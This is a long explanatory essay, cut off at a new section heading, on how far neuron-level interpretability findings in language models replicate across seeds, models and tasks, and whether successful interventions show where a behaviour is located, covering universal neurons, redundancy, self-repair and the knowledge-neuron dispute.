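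Extra generation seeds don't help either, because only a new training seed produces a new model. Results tables often list only "seeds", so readers have to work out which kind is meant. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), for example, examines neurons tied to the agent of a sentence (whoever performs the action) in two sizes of GPT-2, with five seeds each. OpenAI released one GPT-2 of each size, and the researchers froze it and trained only a question-answering component on top, so the seeds can't have varied GPT-2 itself. The ten runs therefore cover only two GPT-2 models, and the results differed between them. Zeroing the neurons lowered performance by 9.4 per cent in GPT-2 Small and by 0.8 per cent in GPT-2 Medium.

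### How much *k* models can show

Let $p$ be the share of all models in which a finding holds. The chance that it holds in every one of $k$ independently drawn models is $p^k$. If $p$ is so low that this chance is under 5 per cent, a perfect record would be surprising, so the 95 per cent lower bound on $p$ is

$$p_{\text{low}}=0.05^{1/k}.$$

The table gives this bound, and the corresponding one for a finding that fails in a single model.

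| Models tested | 1 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound if the finding holds in all | 5% | 47% | 61% | 86% |
| Lower bound if it holds in all but one | 0% | 25% | 42% | 78% |

A success in one model is compatible with a finding that holds in only one model out of twenty. Even after four successes in four models, the finding could fail in half of all models. To raise the lower bound to 90 per cent of models, a researcher would need 29 successes and no failures.

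Even these figures are optimistic, because researchers don't choose models at random. They use models with open weights, mostly small ones, and often begin with the model in which they first noticed the effect. That model is part of the selection set and shouldn't count towards $k$.

Models from one family also provide less evidence than independent models, because they share much of their training data, design and training recipe. The formula for repeated generations from one prompt applies here too. If the outcomes in any two models have a correlation of 0.5, four models provide only as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones, and the bound falls from 47 per cent to about 15. A base model and its instruction-tuned version are even more alike, because tuning starts from the finished weights and usually changes them only a little. Testing both is almost like testing one model twice. For the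 keystone neurons, nineteen successes would give a bound of 85 per cent if the models were independent, but only 55 per cent if each of the five developers' models counted as one.

Related models are still worth testing. If an effect found in one size of GPT-2 is absent in another, there is little reason to expect it in Qwen.

### What can recur when neurons cannot be matched

A neuron's number identifies it only within its own model. The feed-forward block adds up its neurons' contributions, so their order doesn't matter. Swapping neurons 12 and 900 of a layer, along with all their weights, wouldn't change what the model computes.

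A replication in a new model has to repeat the selection procedure, and the researcher has to say beforehand what should recur. It could be the function (some neurons respond to plural subjects), the relative depth (they lie about a third of the way up), the size of the set, or the effect of intervening. One of these can recur without the others. For example, the edits to Gemma 4 reduced looping in two models, but they involved two neurons in one model and 1,062 in the other.

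*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares whole patterns of effects across six models. For each of 46 tasks, the researchers found the 0.1 per cent of neurons that an attribution score tied most strongly to the task. They ablated each task's neurons and measured the damage to every other task, which gives 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks per model. They then compared the models two at a time using Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation, which averaged 0.59. This means that if ablation did more damage on task pair A than on task pair B in one model, the same was true in another model about 80 per cent of the time. To compare where the neurons lie, they expressed each layer as a percentage of its model's depth.

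This is a sensible way to replicate a finding across models without matching individual neurons. But part of the agreement may arise because almost any ablation harms certain tasks in every model. The damage patterns would then correlate even if the neurons were poorly chosen. Ablating the same number of random neurons in the same layers of each model, and correlating those damage patterns too, would show how much of the 0.59 correlation comes from the fragility of these tasks.

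### Training seeds

The least demanding test of generality is to retrain the same model design on the same data, changing only the random seed. A finding that fails this test is unlikely to hold across model families. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, ran part of this test on Pythia-14M, a very small research model that comes in nine versions trained with different seeds. They studied how a model resolves the meaning of an ambiguous word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how well distances between the model's internal vectors for "lamb" matched people's ratings of how related the two meanings are.

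Behaviour developed in much the same way in all nine versions, with sharp changes at similar points in training. But the attention head that attended most strongly from the ambiguous word to the clue was in layer 3 in about half of the versions and in layer 4 in the others. A paper based on one version could have concluded that disambiguation happens in layer 3, which would have been wrong for about half of the versions. A looser claim, that the head lies around the middle of this six-layer model, would have been true of all nine.

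These are attention heads, and the comparison across seeds covers their attention patterns but not the effect of removing them. Rivière and Trott ablated heads only in the standard releases of Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M. In Pythia-14M, zeroing the selected heads reduced the score by about 21 percentage points more than zeroing control heads did, with both reductions measured as a percentage of the intact model's score. In Pythia-410M, the difference was under one point on average, and there was none in the best-performing layer. Pythia-410M has 384 heads and Pythia-14M has 24, so each head is a smaller part of the larger model, and other heads may do the same job.

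#### Universal neurons

For neurons themselves, the reference point is still Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They took five GPT-2 models that differ in training seed and recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens. For each neuron $i$ in one model, they looked for the neuron $j$ in each other model $m$ with the most similar activations, and computed the excess correlation

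$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m}-\max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\Big).$$

Here $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation, $M$ is the set of other models, and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer in the other model. Subtracting $\bar\rho$ matters because the highest of tens of thousands of correlations will look fairly high by chance, and because neurons that only carry the same information as a layer would match random mixtures just as well.

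Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3 per cent. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 Small. They concede that they had no principled reason for setting the threshold at 0.5. They also compared models that shared a design and training data, which makes matches more likely, and one would expect fewer matches between model families.

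This is less discouraging for a study of a few neurons than it may seem. Universal neurons tend to have a clear meaning. They are usually inactive and occasionally very active, and some respond to a particular letter, to negation or to medical text. Gurnee and colleagues found universal neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. A neuron that a paper singles out because it does something recognisable is therefore probably more likely than average to have a counterpart in other models. The best matches also tended to lie at similar depths. The method only pairs single neurons, so it misses any function that one neuron performs in one model and many share in another.

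The 2024 paper presents its result as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most behaviour. Arora and colleagues' finding that about 200 neurons suffice for subject–verb agreement doesn't contradict this, because neurons can give an exact account of one model even if researchers have to work out a new account for the next.

Later work has followed these neurons through training. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, examined five GPT-2 Small models after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps. The universal share rose from 4.74 to 5.71 per cent, and over 80 per cent of universal neurons were still universal at the later checkpoints. (They compared models two at a time instead of averaging over four, so their percentages aren't comparable with the earlier ones.)

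They also report that zeroing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. The second result is hard to believe if taken literally, since the others make up about 94 per cent of the feed-forward neurons. Perhaps the control was a smaller group. Another weakness of the comparison is that universal neurons typically have large weights, as Gurnee and colleagues had found, so zeroing one is probably a larger intervention than zeroing an average neuron.

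#### Drift within one training run

Neurons can exchange roles even without a new seed. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed 169 constructs of the Python programming language through the training of OpenCoder-1.5B on two trillion tokens. For 16 of them, Python's grammar dictates the next token. On those tokens the model was as good as it would get within the first 4 per cent of training. Its dependence on the neurons carrying the constructs kept growing. Compared with removing a random set, removing them cost an extra 0.06 nats after 4 billion tokens, 0.25 after 84 billion and 0.40 at the end. (A nat is a unit of log-probability; a loss of 0.40 cuts the probability of the right token by about a third.)

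Meanwhile, the set kept changing. When Wilam took the neurons that had carried a construct at 84 billion tokens and removed them from the finished model, he could not distinguish the effect from that of removing a random set. The turnover was only partly random, since a neuron that left a set was three times as likely as a matched neuron to return. A finding of no stability needs a positive control to show that the method could have detected a set settling down. Wilam inserted artificial cases of settling into the data, and the method detected 99 per cent of those within its stated range.

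The 80 per cent persistence that Nandan and colleagues found does not contradict this result, because a neuron can keep a counterpart in another model without remaining one of the neurons a particular construct depends on. Wilam's study covers one model and one kind of text, with a constant learning rate. Many developers lower the rate towards the end of training, which might stabilise the sets of neurons.

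### Reading a test on four models

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) test an intervention in several models. It overwrites one layer's entire running state at chosen tokens, rather than changing a few neurons. They study in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in the prompt. In the main experiment, the prompt contains five examples of repeating a word ("cat" becomes "cat cat"). They replace the state at the example tokens with the average state from prompts about writing words in capitals. If the model then writes the new word in capitals, they count a transfer.

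In Llama 3.2 3B, this worked in 96 per cent of 50 trials. Cheng and Zhang then ran ten trials in each of four models. The intervals below are calculated from those counts.

| Model | Best layer | Relative depth | Transfers in 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8 of 28 | 0.29 | 9 | 60–98% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 of 16 | 0.31 | 6 | 31–83% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 of 28 | 0.29 | 9 | 60–98% |
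| Gemma 2 2B | 8 of 26 | 0.31 | 4 | 17–69% |

The researchers write that the key finding replicates in all four models. This is fair if it means only that transfer occurs, because states from random sources produced no transfers in their control experiment. Four independent successes would give a 95 per cent lower confidence bound of 47 per cent on the share of models in which the finding holds. But two of the models are Llamas, and the researchers made the discovery in the larger one. Counting only the other three models lowers the bound to 37 per cent.

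The size of the effect is much less certain. The average rate is 0.70, but with only four models its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to the maximum of 1. The 95 per cent prediction interval for a fifth model covers everything from 0 to 1. Both intervals assume roughly normal variation between models, which is crude for rates. Ten trials per model are also too few to tell how much the models really differ. Even the gap between nine transfers and four has a p-value of 0.057 by Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions in small samples.

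The relative depth recurs more consistently than anything else in the table, but it is somewhat less precise than it appears. In the main model, Cheng and Zhang report results for layer 8 but for no other layer between 4 and 10, so the true peak could be anywhere in that range. They describe the window at about 30 per cent depth as universal, which is a broad claim to base on four models of at most about three billion parameters.

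The replication used a single pair of tasks, which had worked very well in the main model. Across all 56 pairs that Cheng and Zhang tried in the main model, the average transfer rate was 16.7 per cent, and only seven pairs reached 50 per cent. Testing more models would not show that the finding holds for more tasks.

### From one task to another

Language-specific neurons illustrate this problem. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) recounts that several groups reported in 2024 that multilingual models contain small sets of neurons for individual languages. Deactivating a language's neurons made the model worse at writing that language, and manipulating a small set could control which language it wrote in. These results gave reason to hope that activating the Hindi neurons would make a model better at tasks in Hindi.

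The usual way to find such neurons is language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. For each neuron, the researcher measures how often its activation is above zero in each language and rescales these frequencies to add up to 1. If $P^l$ is the rescaled frequency for language $l$, the score is

$$\text{LAPE}=-\sum_l P^l\log P^l.$$

A neuron that is equally active in 16 languages scores $\log 16\approx2.8$, and one that is active in a single language scores 0, so low scores mark language-specific neurons. Mondal and colleagues also tried a method that counts a neuron as active only when its activation exceeds a high percentile of the activations. The two methods selected largely different neurons.

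They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on a task in English, then tested each model in another language with that language's neurons fixed at their mean, their 90th percentile, zero or their 10th percentile. On the XNLI benchmark, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu. On XQuAD, the models answered questions about a passage in Vietnamese, Hindi and Chinese.

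On XNLI, only 7 of the 48 combinations of model, method, language and setting beat the unedited model, and the largest gain was 0.6 percentage points. On XQuAD, 6 of 48 beat it. The best result there was in Llama, where the share of exact answers in Chinese rose from 56 to 61 per cent. The same setting in the same model, but with the LAPE neurons, cut that share to 10 per cent. Because the five-point gain was the best of 48 attempts, it would need a test on fresh data before anyone relied on it.

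Fine-tuning the language-specific neurons worked no better. Mondal and colleagues trained small additions to the weights of these neurons, the attention layers and the output component, leaving the other neurons unchanged. Without any test-time intervention, Llama's XNLI scores stayed within half a point of the original scores. Tuning randomly chosen neurons instead gave similar results, which suggests that the attention layers had already learned what the task required.

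Mondal and colleagues' negative result is convincing for the hypothesis they tested, but their claim that zeroing the neurons does not significantly harm task performance is too strong. It holds on XNLI, where scores fell by at most 1.6 points. But on XQuAD, zeroing the LAPE neurons cut Llama's share of exact answers from 41 to 32 per cent in Vietnamese, from 38 to 23 in Hindi and from 56 to 33 in Chinese, and the drops in Mistral Nemo were larger. So these neurons can matter for question answering, but changing them mostly makes performance worse.

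The 2024 findings concerned the language a model writes, so none of this refutes them. It does show that control over one behaviour need not carry over to a related one. The label "Hindi neuron" suggests that it does, and the label may be wrong in other ways too. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which repeats its interventions in two Llama models and one Gemma model, argues that such units track the writing system more than the structure of the language.

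Sometimes an intervention carries over in part. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied attention heads that copy irrelevant words from earlier in a prompt. For instance, after "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the model becomes more likely to answer "Tokyo". For each of 19 relations, such as country and capital or object and colour, they searched Llama 3.1 8B for the 80 heads whose removal most reduced this effect, then tested each set on the other relations.

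A set of heads worked best on its own relation, less well on related ones and least well on unrelated ones. Zheng and Shi infer that every search finds some heads shared across relations and some specific to one. The better evidence for shared heads is that the set from a search on mixed relations had an average of 33 heads in common with a single relation's set, against 6 expected by chance. Zheng and Shi point out that 75 of the 80 heads in the mixed set also appear in at least one relation's own set. This is weak evidence, because about 63 would appear by chance if the 19 relations' sets of 80 were drawn at random from the model's 1,024 heads.

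The mixed set also corrected the copying slightly better on average than the sets tailored to each relation, and it did less harm to ordinary factual completion. Researchers who want an intervention that works across tasks should therefore search on several tasks from the start. The repetition edit to Qwen, which was found by searching on many different prompts, also held up.

### When one model is enough

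Defenders of single-model studies correctly reply that many claims concern only one model. A company that runs one chatbot and wants it to loop less often doesn't need a lower bound on the share of all models in which a finding holds. It needs to know whether the finding holds for the requests its own users will send, so it should spend its budget on testing more prompts. One model is also enough to support an existence claim, such as the one based on Arora and colleagues' capital neuron.

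But a claim about one model applies only to the weights the researcher tested. Further training changes the weights, and Wilam's results show that a list of neurons can become outdated while the behaviour stays the same. A short round of fine-tuning changes a model far less than two trillion tokens of training, so an edit may well still work afterwards. The company can check by rerunning its held-out prompts on the updated model, with and without the edit.

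## Does a successful intervention show where a behaviour is located?

In the customer-service example, zeroing neuron B reduced needless apologies, but so did zeroing many of its neighbours. Suppose instead that zeroing another neuron, C, removes most needless apologies on fresh messages, that zeroing any matched random neuron has a much smaller effect, and that the same procedure finds neurons like C in other models. An engineer could rely on zeroing C to reduce apologies, but the apologies might still not come from C in particular. Other neurons may carry the same signal or start producing apologies once C is zeroed, or zeroing C may work through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

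### Several neurons with the same signal

Suppose the model apologises whenever an internal total exceeds 5, and neurons C, D and E each add 2 to it. Zeroing any one of them lowers the total from 6 to 4 and stops the apology. Three teams could each correctly report that zeroing a neuron stops the apology, and each name a different "apology neuron". Zeroing randomly chosen neurons for comparison wouldn't reveal the problem, because hardly any of the layer's thousands of neurons contribute to the total. If the threshold were 3 instead, zeroing any one neuron wouldn't stop the apology, and a team that tested neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters.

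Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found a real case close to the second one. They scored the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts and grouped those that unusually often ranked among the most important on the same prompts. They call these groups communities. To test a community on new prompts, they compared the model's probabilities for the next token before an intervention, $p$, and after it, $q$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

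$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}.$$

The divergence is zero when nothing has changed. A community counts as necessary if zeroing it gives a divergence of at least 0.7. It counts as sufficient if the divergence stays at or below 0.2 when the researchers zero all the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers, apart from a few that matter on a large share of prompts. They also check that zeroing the community along with the other neurons in those layers substantially damages the prediction, since any group would look sufficient in layers that the prediction doesn't need.

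One community consists of six neurons in six layers and promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", zeroing these six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons did almost nothing. Keeping only the six and four of the generally important neurons, and zeroing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave a median of 0.053. The researchers then tried all 64 subsets of the six on 100 prompts where the community had passed the tests, with the other neurons in those layers still zeroed.

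| Community neurons kept | Mean divergence from the intact model |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

A researcher who removed one neuron at a time would conclude that none of the six matters. One who kept only one at a time would attribute the behaviour to the neuron in layer 14, although the model does almost equally well without it. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. But in another community, which copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

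The vowel community is good evidence of localization to a group, because the researchers drew the 8,000 prompts without first checking whether the community passed on them, and because general damage would not easily explain the sufficiency result. But passing the tests on some prompts is weaker evidence than it seems. With thousands of groups and many combinations of layers to try, some groups will pass by luck or because they happen to contain one important neuron. Communities of up to 128 neurons passed on 10.3 per cent of new prompts, in at least one layer. In a smaller comparison, real communities covered 9.9 per cent of prompts, and groups made by shuffling neurons between communities covered 2.9 per cent.

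### Neurons that take over after an ablation

In a second hypothetical case, neuron F adds 4 to the apology total and neuron K adds 2. Neuron G, in a later layer, adds nothing while F is active but adds 3 when F is zeroed. Zeroing F therefore lowers the total from 6 to 5, and zeroing K lowers it from 6 to 4. Both effects are real and would replicate, but the researcher wrongly ranks K above F, which normally contributes twice as much.

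Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. It differs from redundancy because G contributes nothing until somebody intervenes. A researcher can tell them apart by recording the other neurons' activations with and without the ablation, or by zeroing F while holding G at its usual value. Here the second experiment would lower the total by 4, F's normal contribution. Shilov and colleagues measured only the final predictions in their subset experiment, so it doesn't show whether the remaining neurons became more active or were already contributing enough.

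### A route the model does not normally use

Neuron M, also hypothetical, responds to legal text and is inactive on customer messages. A researcher forces its activation to ten times its usual maximum. This activates later neurons that make the model begin formal letters, which contain no apologies. The number of replies with an apology falls from 60 in 100 to 10. The effect also appears on new messages, and activating random neurons equally strongly doesn't produce it. But M was inactive in all 100 original replies, so it can't explain why only 60 of them contained an apology.

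Nobody knows the correct mechanism in a real network, which makes such cases hard to recognise. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by planting extra pathways in four models with up to seven billion parameters. Each planted unit computes

$$a(x)=\max(0,\;u\cdot x-b),$$

where $x$ is the input to a feed-forward block and $u$ is a fixed direction. They set $b$ slightly above the highest value of $u\cdot x$ on any test prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of those prompts and becomes active only when an intervention pushes the model beyond its normal range.

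The researchers intervened on the model's whole running state at one token, so their results apply to neuron studies only by analogy. In one task, a prompt about a king should continue with "he", and an intervention succeeds if it makes the model answer "she". If the answer changes back to "he" when they then switch off the planted pathways, the intervention worked through the wrong mechanism.

One of the methods they tested, distributed alignment search, trains a direction in the running state so that swapping the state's component along it between two prompts will also swap their answers. On the pronoun task, the trained directions relied mainly on the planted pathways in 81 to 100 per cent of their successes, depending on the model and the kind of pathway. This range excludes one kind, in which every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination of values is unusual. The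 search found the planted pathways because its training objective did not favour the model's own mechanism. On subject–verb agreement, where GPT-2 has a strong signal of its own, the trained directions relied on the planted pathways in at most 7 per cent of successes.

Even a correct direction can act through the wrong pathway if it is applied too strongly, which is more directly relevant to studies that amplify neurons. When the researchers applied directions trained on the *unmodified* models at up to four times normal strength, 31 to 77 per cent of the successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on the planted pathways.

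The obvious safeguard, checking how far the altered state lies from normal ones, did worse than guessing on the pronoun task because successes by the wrong mechanism tended to lie closer to normal states. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can be enough to activate a planted pathway, while genuine successes often need a larger one. Their own test forces every neuron in later layers back into the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears.

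AUROC here is the chance that the test ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, and guessing gives 0.5. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8 per cent of successes by standard methods depended on out-of-range neurons. This is only limited reassurance, because the same check detected at most 2.6 per cent of known wrong-mechanism successes that used only in-range neurons. Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, with about 30 per cent of its successes on subject–verb agreement looking suspicious when the researchers barred the search from the most obvious directions. They call these successes candidates because nobody can confirm the mechanism in an unmodified model.

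The researchers also repeated one GPT-2 experiment with the same code and seed on a different graphics processor. One detector's AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.51, and their own test's fell from 0.86 to 0.76. The wrong mechanism accounted for 246 of 1,024 successes on the first machine and 66 of 853 on the second. Reporting only the success rate would have hidden this change in mechanisms. The researchers attribute these changes to numerical differences that led training to produce different directions.

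### The knowledge-neuron dispute

The longest-running argument about localization concerns facts. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues claimed that a few feed-forward neurons express a given fact. They studied BERT, which has 36,864 such neurons, using sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". Their data covered 27,738 facts, with about nine wordings for each type of fact.

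They scored each neuron by integrated gradients:

$$\text{Attr}_j=\bar a_j\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar a_j)}{\partial a_j}\,d\alpha.$$

$P(a)$ is the probability of the right answer when neuron $j$ has activation $a$, and $\bar a_j$ is its normal activation. They approximated the integral in 20 steps. For each wording, they kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only neurons that recurred in more than 70 per cent of a fact's wordings, adjusting this threshold in steps of 5 percentage points until an average of two to five neurons per fact remained. Because they chose the threshold to produce two to five neurons, that range isn't a finding about how many neurons a fact needs.

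The final sets averaged 4.13 neurons. Zeroing them lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure using each neuron's activation as its score. Zeroing or doubling the neurons selected this way changed the probability by less than 2 per cent. These neurons were the more active ones on ordinary web text, so high activation alone doesn't explain the effect. Facts of different types shared almost no neurons, so the sets were also fairly specific.

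The suppression test is less independent than it looks. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral equals $P(\bar a_j)-P(0)$, which is exactly the drop in probability from zeroing neuron $j$ alone, so choosing neurons by this score is selection on the outcome. The researchers mention no separate prompts for the test. The doubling result is better evidence because the score doesn't cover activations above normal.

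#### Grammar passes the same test

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the same procedure, with its adjustable threshold, to grammar. In BERT, it picked out one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". The search returned the plural neuron for every plural determiner-noun pair. Zeroing that neuron also lowered the probability of words the search had never used, such as "both" and "several". By the procedure's own measures, grammatical number was about as localized as facts, and in the same upper layers.

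If agreement between "those" and "horses" passes the test as well as the capital of Ireland does, passing it can't show that a network has a special store for facts, although both agreement and facts could still be localized. Niu and colleagues accept that the neurons carry concentrated information but deny that it amounts to knowledge. Their evidence is that zeroing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely. That word can go with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often goes with plurals, so the neuron seems to follow word frequencies at least partly, not only a grammatical rule.

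Their second objection is that the edits rarely changed the answer. The largest change in the four sets of test pairs they list was from 100 per cent correct determiners before the edit to 94.8 per cent after it, in BERT. They quote success rates of 1.66 to 47.86 per cent for knowledge-neuron edits to facts. This doesn't contradict Dai and colleagues' result. If the right answer has a probability of 0.90, a 29 per cent reduction leaves it at 0.64, which still makes it the top answer. But most of the support for that answer must then come from elsewhere in the network, or from neurons that compensate.

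They also proposed two tests, symmetry and synonymy, that a change to a model's knowledge ought to pass, and applied them to ROME, an editing method from 2022. ROME changes the output weights of a whole feed-forward block, so this part of the dispute isn't about a few neurons. Its edits worked on at least 96 per cent of the prompts they targeted. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada", which fails the symmetry test. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain, which fails the synonymy test. Both GPT-2 XL and the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 scored much lower on these tests than on the targeted prompts.

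The synonymy failure is the more damaging of the two. A model might store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" as separate associations, so an edit that affects only one of them could still be in the right place for that one. It is harder to defend the claim that an edit has reached the model's information about toothache if the edit doesn't change its answers about "tooth pain".

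#### Different wordings, different neurons

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, removed the step that merges wordings and looked up the neurons for each wording separately. If a fact has its own neurons, rephrasing the question should lead to the same ones. For each fact they computed

$$\text{consistency}=\frac{\text{neurons found for more than one wording}}{\text{neurons found for any wording}}.$$

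In Llama 3 8B, 77 per cent of facts fell below the researchers' threshold for consistency under all three localization methods. That figure depends on the threshold chosen, but even the facts classed as consistent had average scores of only 0.14 to 0.19, so over four fifths of the neurons were identified for only one wording.

Zeroing the neurons' weights gave similar results. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B, zeroing the neurons found for one wording had a success score of 0.34 on that wording and 0.04 on the others. Zeroing the neurons found for all the wordings together raised the score on the other wordings to 0.40, but perplexity roughly doubled and the score for leaving unrelated facts unchanged fell from 0.90 to 0.50.

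Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons are tied to the question rather than the fact, and that attention selects which ones are used. Redundancy would explain the low consistency equally well. If many neurons carry the same fact, small differences between prompts will determine which of them score highest, much as the ranking of loop-promoting neurons in Gemma 4 changed from one loop to the next. Noise in the scores may also contribute. Under any of these explanations, a search using a single wording doesn't identify a definitive set of neurons for a fact.

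The neuron communities provide a more recent test of the dispute, because the search for them didn't start from facts or grammar. Shilov and colleagues had a language model label 5,281 communities by function. It assigned 42 per cent to common phrases, 20 per cent to the suppression of particular words, and 3.7 per cent to retrieval and computation, a class that includes factual recall, arithmetic and copying from the prompt. This fits Niu and colleagues' view that feed-forward neurons mostly hold patterns of wording. However, the labels may be inaccurate, and the method examines only the last token of a prompt, so it would miss a fact that the model retrieves earlier, for instance while processing the name "Ireland".

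### Where tracing points and where editing works

A related question is whether a good map of a behaviour shows where to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with causal tracing, the method that ROME's designers had used to choose which layer to edit. Tracing adds noise to the name of a fact's subject, which ruins the answer, and then restores the original internal state at one place:

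$$\text{tracing effect}=P(\text{answer}\mid\text{noise, state restored})-P(\text{answer}\mid\text{noise}).$$

Adding noise to a prompt about the city where the Space Needle stands lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a state brings the answer back, that state must contain information about the answer. In practice, researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once.

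Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters. The editing method ROME normally edits layer 6, but many facts appeared to lie outside the early-to-middle layers, for example in layers 16 to 20. If editing works best where a fact is stored, edits at layer 6 should have worked best for facts with a strong tracing effect there. Instead, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success at layer 6 was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

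ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last. This clearly shows that an edit can succeed at almost any layer, so a successful edit at layer 6 is no evidence that the fact was in that layer. The experiment doesn't show that tracing is wrong about where the information is, however. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation left for tracing to explain, and the 94.7 per cent probably reflects mainly the failures in the last layer.

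The researchers also tried variants of the editing task. In the one closest to tracing, where the edit has to restore the right answer despite the noise, editing success did correlate with the tracing effect. Even in that variant, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

They conclude that a better understanding of a model's mechanism may not always show how best to change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues agree about tracing but reject this conclusion, arguing that the available maps are too crude and that a map of the whole circuit, including attention, would help. Neither study could test this, because neither had such a map.

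### Encoded and used information

Dai and colleagues also reported that their neurons were more active on texts that stated the fact, and researchers often use such detection results to support localization. Antverg and Belinkov examined how far detection can be trusted as evidence of localization. They worked mostly with a multilingual version of BERT and studied properties such as tense, number and gender. They called each of the 768 coordinates of a word's internal vector a "neuron".

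They compared three ways of ranking the coordinates. The first uses the weights of a linear probe. The second builds up a probe that assumes normally distributed values, adding at each step the coordinate that improves it most. The third, their own, needs no probe and ranks coordinates by the difference between their average values for, say, singular and plural words. They then tested each ranking, its reverse and a random order with both probes, in 156 combinations of language, property and layer.

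In about half of the combinations, both probes did best with the top neurons of each ranking, worse with a random selection and worst with the bottom neurons, as one would hope. In the other half, one probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other probe did with its own best ranking. In some of these cases the normal-distribution probe did better, partly because it tended to memorise which words had which label. In others it failed because the values were far from normally distributed. A good probe can therefore reach high accuracy even when it is given a bad list of neurons.

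To find out which coordinates the model uses, the researchers changed them and looked at its predictions. They learned little from zeroing coordinates. They could usually zero about 400 of the 768 in layer 2 without affecting the output, and when zeroing more caused errors, the model mostly predicted common words or stray punctuation. Shifting the coordinates from their average for one value of a property towards their average for another worked much better. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 coordinates turned 37 per cent of words into the same word with the other gender, while zeroing the same 50 did this for none, so a researcher who tried only zeroing would have concluded that gender wasn't encoded there.

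The ranking that needs no probe was mediocre at detection, but it was usually the best at finding coordinates whose shift changed the prediction in the intended way. Antverg and Belinkov take this as evidence that encoded and used information overlap but are not the same. Their ranking may have had an unfair advantage, because it puts first the coordinates with the largest difference in averages, and the intervention shifts each coordinate in proportion to that difference. The intervention therefore shifted this ranking's top coordinates the most. It also moved the top coordinate by eight times the difference, far beyond its usual values, so it could have changed the prediction through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. The distinction between encoded and used information still holds, but this comparison may overstate how well their ranking finds what the model uses.

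### When control is enough

Many people who edit models, like the company that only wants its chatbot to loop less, don't need to know the mechanism. ROME reliably changed the answers to the prompts it targeted, even when tracing placed the fact in a layer other than the one edited. Liu and Chen similarly note that unusual internal activity may be acceptable when the claim is only that an intervention can control a behaviour.

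This reply is weakest when the aim is to remove something completely. Someone who wants a model to forget a private address might zero the neurons linked to one question and find that the model no longer answers it. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, such an erasure seldom carried over to rephrased questions, so the model could well still give the address when asked in other words. Testing many rewordings would reveal this without any theory of where the address is stored, but it can't rule out wordings that nobody tried.

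## Replicating a neuron study: hallucination neurons as the case

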